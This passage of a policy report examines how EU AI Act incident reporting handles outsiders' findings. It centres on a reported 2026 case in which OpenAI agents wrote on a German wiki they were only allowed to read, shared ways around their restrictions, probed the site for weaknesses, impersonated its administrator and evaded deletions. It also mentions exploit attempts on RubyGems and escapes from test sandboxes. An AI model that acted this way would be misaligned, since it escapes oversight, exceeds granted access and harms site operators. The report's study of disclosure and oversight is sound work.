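Including Article 55 in the entry point would spare OpenAI some paperwork after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would do little for outside researchers, because the entry point is for companies with a legal duty to report. ENISA's plan to accept voluntary reports on its CRA platform would help researchers more, at least for security flaws.

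### Which flaws have a legal route?

The table shows where the researcher could report different kinds of findings. The CRA column covers the period from December 2027, when Article 15 starts to apply.

| Finding | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS 2 coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes a phone app's assistant send a user's files to an attacker | Yes | Yes |
| The same flaw exists in a chatbot available only in a browser | No | Yes |
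| A company has left unpublished weights in an open cloud folder | Probably not | Probably |
| A prompt makes a phone app reveal strangers' medical details from the model's training data | Arguable | Arguable |
| A jailbreak makes a chatbot write malware | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A jailbreak yields instructions for a nerve agent | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model deceives its users or resists being switched off, without any attacker | No | No |

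The cloud folder is outside the CRA because the regulation covers products, not a manufacturer's whole network. It is less clear whether the CRA covers the medical details. It protects the confidentiality of data that a product stores or processes, and a model that repeats its training data has arguably stored it. But a company might reply that the prompt didn't break any access control.

The last row matters most for the risks that AI researchers worry about. Cybersecurity law assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness, but a model can mislead its own developers without an attacker. Of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine, only large-scale cyber-attacks clearly overlap with these laws. For chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, a researcher usually has a legal route only if the flaw also endangers someone's data or systems. For example, if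 a jailbreak that produced a nerve-agent recipe also made an AI agent hand over another user's files, the researcher could report the file leak to a national coordinator and describe the recipe in the same message.

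## What has happened to outsiders' findings since the rules took effect?

In September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had used an obscure German website as a message board. They had found a weakness in how OpenAI controlled its models, though nobody appears to have been hurt. The case was an early test of how the EU's rules work when outsiders find a flaw.

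### The agents on DseWiki

DseWiki is a site for German-speaking software developers that anyone could edit. It is about 25 years old and had received around ten edits in the previous 20 years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. On 11 May, automated accounts began filling it with pages. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that by 2 July the researchers had counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* gives higher figures, about 18,000 posts and more than 3,700 agent identities, perhaps because it counts more of the activity.

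The agents were researching questions on the web in several rounds. From the second round on, they had much less time to find an answer, and some received questions that other agents had already answered, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. An agent that left its answer on the wiki could therefore save others the search. The agents also told each other which questions might come next. They were allowed to use the web, unlike the agents that escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) explains. But they were only supposed to read websites, not write on them.

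The agents also did worse things than copy answers. They exchanged ways around their restrictions, looked for security weaknesses in the site and posed as one of its administrators under a nearly identical username. When the real administrator started deleting their pages in alphabetical order, the agents gave some new pages names beginning with "ZZZ". For five days the administrator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time.

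The activity went undetected until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The administrator had noticed the pages in June, but they looked like spam and their origin was still unknown. The researchers recognised them because they were searching the internet for signs that AI agents were communicating through public websites. About half the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, and server records linked much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI did not confirm the connection at first, but later acknowledged on X that the agents were its own.

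The researchers found all this just by reading public pages. They didn't need an OpenAI account, so the company had no account to suspend and probably no terms of service to invoke. A researcher who finds a jailbreak by testing a chatbot is much more exposed to such action.

### Who told the AI Office?

The order of events is fairly clear, except for when OpenAI learned of the problem and what it told the Commission.

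| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | The agents' activity on DseWiki begins |
| 21 June | Visits to the site from a source linked to OpenAI |
| 22 June | The agents' activity falls sharply |
| 2 July | End of the period in the researchers' count |
| Late August | The researchers discover the activity |
| 4 September | They publish their report |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that it has an incident report from OpenAI |
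| 16 September | OpenAI announces a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models |
| 18 September | Euractiv reports that OpenAI had not reported the DseWiki incident |

The researchers suspect that OpenAI intervened in June, because the agents' activity fell the day after the visits. If they are right, the company knew about the problem about ten weeks before the public did. But the visits don't prove this, since they could have come from other software at OpenAI, or from an employee who saw the pages without understanding what had happened.

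OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it did not have permission to examine the report before publication. The usual reason for warning the maker first was weaker here, because the activity had largely stopped two months earlier and the report did not include a working jailbreak. Sending OpenAI an advance copy might still have cleared up some facts. OpenAI has since disputed some of the researchers' interpretations, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*, which relays Reuters.

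On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed, in response to a journalist's question about the wiki, that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but he would not give its date. He said the Commission was examining it and that such reports must describe a company's proposed measures accurately. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) and Swissinfo both present his statement as part of the DseWiki story, and Bénin Web TV says explicitly that the report was about the wiki.

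But Regnier's quoted words don't specify which incident the report covered, and OpenAI had already filed a report about Hugging Face. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, Maximilian Henning writes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident. His account is somewhat more convincing than the earlier ones because it separates the incidents more carefully. However, he doesn't attribute that particular statement to the Commission, and OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki incident in a report mainly about Hugging Face.

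OpenAI may have told the AI Office about DseWiki before 4 September, in which case the office knew of it without the researchers' help. It may have filed a report because the researchers were about to publish or had just done so. Or it may never have filed one, and officials learned of the case from the press. In each case, there is no sign that the researchers used an official channel, and the AI Office's three channels were not open to them for such a finding anyway. The finding came up in the Commission's press room within three days of publication.

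Publication also worked because the finding made a good news story. Reuters covered it, and thousands of AI agents chatting on a forgotten website are easy to describe. A researcher with a statistical result about a model's safeguards could publish on the same day and get no response from EU regulators. A researcher who had found a jailbreak that produces nerve-agent instructions could not safely publish the most persuasive part of her evidence.

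In the United States, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores responded to the case by asking whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules (Fortune, 2026). His question assumes that the EU got an answer about the wiki, but Euractiv's account casts doubt on that. OpenAI did answer the EU about Hugging Face.

### Was DseWiki a serious incident?

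The agents' vandalism of the wiki was probably not a "serious incident" under Article 3(49) of the Act. The agents did not kill or injure anyone, and a dormant wiki is not critical infrastructure. The site's owner lost time and had to change its access rules but could restore the pages, so serious harm to property seems unlikely. Published accounts report no evidence of an infringement of fundamental rights, such as the agents obtaining personal data. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, but vagueness alone would not make vandalism of a wiki one of the four listed harms.

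The Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits only slightly better. DseWiki let anyone edit its pages, so most of what the agents did required no break-in. They also looked for weaknesses to exploit, and a successful attack could have counted as a breach. If the attempts failed, a signatory could reasonably say that no breach occurred.

The case looks much more like a near miss. It actually happened, so it fits even the narrow reading of that term, provided that it could have led to a serious incident. Thousands of agents were cooperating against their instructions and sharing ways around their restrictions. A serious incident might have resulted if they had used the same methods on a hospital's website. Under the Code, a near miss would give OpenAI a reason to reassess its risk management, but not a duty to file an incident report.

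One could also argue that the wiki belonged in OpenAI's report about Hugging Face, as a near miss connected with that incident. In August, OpenAI described how the agents in the Hugging Face case had built makeshift message boards and divided work among themselves. The agents on DseWiki had done much the same a few weeks earlier. Researchers believe the two groups of agents were separate, but a shared pattern of behavior can still connect the two episodes. The argument depends on what OpenAI knew when it reported, and on whether the Hugging Face breach was itself a serious incident.

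OpenAI might also rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model or system reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an article for the think tank cep, Anselm Küsters argues that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face breach outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports disagreement over what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test.

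The DseWiki agents' task gave them access to the live web, so they didn't have to escape to reach it. That could be called real-world testing, which the exemption doesn't cover, but the Act uses the term mainly for trials of an AI system in its intended use, and an internal question-answering exercise is not an obvious example. The exemption would also help OpenAI little if the agents ran on a model it had already released.

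A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said much the same as Regnier, that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Hugging Face fits this condition better than DseWiki does. DseWiki, a German site, has the more obvious link with Europe, but its agents stayed on the network they had permission to use and had only a tiny effect on the EU market.

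Like the EU, three US states have set a threshold that such cases fail to meet. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define these incidents in essentially the same narrow way, and Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known breakouts had clearly met the definition.

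### Other findings from outside

The report on DseWiki led others to look for similar traces. Within days the four researchers had added ten previously undisclosed websites to their report. Members of Swarmchasers, a volunteer group, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and much of the work still lacked independent confirmation. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

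The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but usually couldn't tell who was running them. This matters because Article 55 places the reporting duty on a particular provider. Someone who finds a hundred strange messages on a school's website doesn't know whether to write to OpenAI, Google or a student running a script. The providers could check their own logs, and the Commission can demand information from them, but a volunteer's request doesn't oblige either to act.

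In a second case, independent researchers reported on 11 September that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software for the Ruby programming language. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts.

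The Commission's position on the RubyGems incident is clearer than in the wiki case. A spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed an official report. Henning suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly. That reading may be correct, because an attempt to exploit a flaw is not one of the four harms and isn't a cybersecurity breach unless it succeeds. The lack of a report therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke the rules, and the Commission did not accuse it of doing so.

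The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, discovered a third case on its own systems. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), the foundation reported on 5 October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky, a consultant, stresses that the incident was not a successful hack and that the foundation, not OpenAI, revealed it. No EU follow-up specific to this case appears to be public.

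| Finding | Who found it | Was there an incident report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on DseWiki | Four independent researchers | Disputed |
| Activity on RubyGems | Independent researchers | No, according to the Commission on 18 September |
| Activity on Wikimedia's sites | The sites' operator | Not known |
| Activity on other small websites | Researchers and volunteers | Not known |

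In July, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before the public heard of them. A Commission official then said that the office would consider whether to "follow up more formally", according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. In the RubyGems case, by contrast, officials still had no formal account from the company a week after outsiders had published theirs.

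Even so, the lack of known reports is weak evidence that there were none. The Act requires the Commission to protect the confidentiality of information it gets from providers, including trade secrets, so an outsider's warning could have led to an incident report, a changed safeguard or a stern letter without anyone outside the company and the AI Office knowing. The four findings above are known because the people who discovered them published them. A researcher who privately emailed a company about a dangerous jailbreak, which is often the responsible thing to do, would leave no public record.

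Public databases don't solve this problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news coverage, so it can show that the press covered an incident but not what a company told a regulator. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), also has a machine-written summary that dates the start of the episode to May 2023, three years too early.

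There is no known case of the AI Office formally refusing to act on an outside finding. The office doesn't have to issue a decision on the letters it receives, and it couldn't enforce the providers' duties until August 2026.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office first used its new investigatory powers in August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests for information that some press reports have merged. One set, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks on compliance, as Mondaq explains. The widely repeated figure of 30 companies therefore refers to the second set, not to companies asked about their treatment of outside testers.

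The Commission's public confirmation on 1 September is consistent with both reported dates, 24 and 29 August. The first request seems more likely to have gone out on 24 August, a Monday, than on 29 August, a Saturday, but the office may also have sent the two sets on different days.

Under Article 91, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. A request is therefore much stronger than the meetings and voluntary reports that came before it. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the July incidents, but the office found them inadequate and so sent both companies requests.

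Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Five days earlier, she had told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Two of these topics matter for outside researchers. By asking about external evaluation, the office could learn how many independent evaluators a company has admitted, how it chose them and whether any lost access after criticising it. The office could also ask about monitoring to find out whether anyone reads reports from the public. But the answers to both might reveal little about uninvited researchers. A company could answer truthfully and completely by describing its contracts with evaluation firms and its analysis of user data,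 without mentioning that a jailbreak report from an outsider has gone unread for months.

The wiki finding does not seem to have led to separate formal proceedings. Press accounts of the investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic focus on Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's model accessed. However, the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. OpenAI could hardly answer that honestly without considering DseWiki, so publishing the researchers' report may have given officials something to check the answer against, though it gives the researchers no part in the proceedings.

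The Commission's public statements became more forceful as the findings accumulated. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Regnier said it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In an October interview with Reuters, Virkkunen said she was assessing the companies' replies and that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. By the end of November, the Commission had announced no fine, recall or finding of infringement in these cases.

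### OpenAI's plans for reporting misbehaviour

OpenAI gave the clearest response to the DseWiki report. When it confirmed that the agents were its own, it also promised new guidelines for disclosing incidents that fall short of a conventional cyberattack, according to dpa-AFX. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) adds that the company wanted standards for itself and the rest of the AI community on when and how to report such incidents.

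On 16 September, OpenAI announced its framework, which Henning describes as an internal one for reporting incidents faster. OpenAI also announced further cases of what it calls misalignment, in which models took actions nobody had intended. If OpenAI applies the framework generously, the public could learn about near misses that Article 55 would never require the company to report.

The plan has two limits. It is a company policy, so OpenAI can narrow it when attention fades, and the Commission cannot fine the company for departing from it. It is also about what OpenAI discloses, whereas an outside researcher needs a place to send a finding and some assurance that a person will answer. OpenAI would still have to notice an incident, or take an outsider's word for it, before it could disclose anything.

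OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach a month late, in an email to a general public inbox. According to Fischer and Presta, it later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's intrusions into three companies' systems, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

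Companies have given outsiders more access after a crisis. OpenAI let the evaluation organisation METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published its results. But OpenAI opened its records voluntarily, after the damage was done. Such access doesn't help someone who notices a weakness earlier and has no relationship with the company.

### Where could a researcher send a jailbreak?

Some signatories had channels for reporting flaws in a model's behaviour before the Commission's powers began. The table gives the most recent known policy for five of them, with its date. These policies may have changed since.

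| Company | Channel for jailbreaks | Main limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A feedback form on model behaviour, and a bounty for jailbreaks that yield dangerous biological information | Only accepted applicants can join the bounty, under a non-disclosure agreement | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | An email address for safety problems, and a bounty for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous questions | The bounty covers selected safeguards and risks | May 2025 |
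| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | Its bug bounty for AI products excludes jailbreaks | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | A security portal, with a bounty for its Copilot products | It is mainly for flaws with consequences for security | February 2025 |
| Mistral | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The researcher could report her nerve-agent jailbreak through some of these channels, but the companies would treat her report very differently. Anthropic explicitly accepts reports of safety problems by email. At Google, she would have to press the same button as a user who dislikes the tone of an answer, even though Google pays for reports of flaws that let an attacker steal a user's data. Much like the Code, the companies therefore have firmer arrangements for security than for a model's behaviour.

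For all five companies, it is also unclear whether they have published the criteria for choosing evaluators that the Code requires, whether their disclosure procedures keep to the 30-business-day limit, and whether their promises not to retaliate cover people who test a model's behaviour without an invitation. OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that protect good-faith security research, but they wrote them with conventional vulnerabilities in mind. The AI Office's questions on external evaluation may produce answers about the criteria and the time limit, though the public might not see those answers.

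OpenAI's bounty also shows that a reporting channel can limit whom researchers may tell. It offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its test questions on biological and chemical dangers, and its non-disclosure agreement covered participants' prompts, results and communications. The freedom to publish that the Code gives evaluators does not extend to everyone who enters a bounty. Our researcher might be paid for her jailbreak but need OpenAI's permission to tell xAI, whose chatbot has the same flaw.
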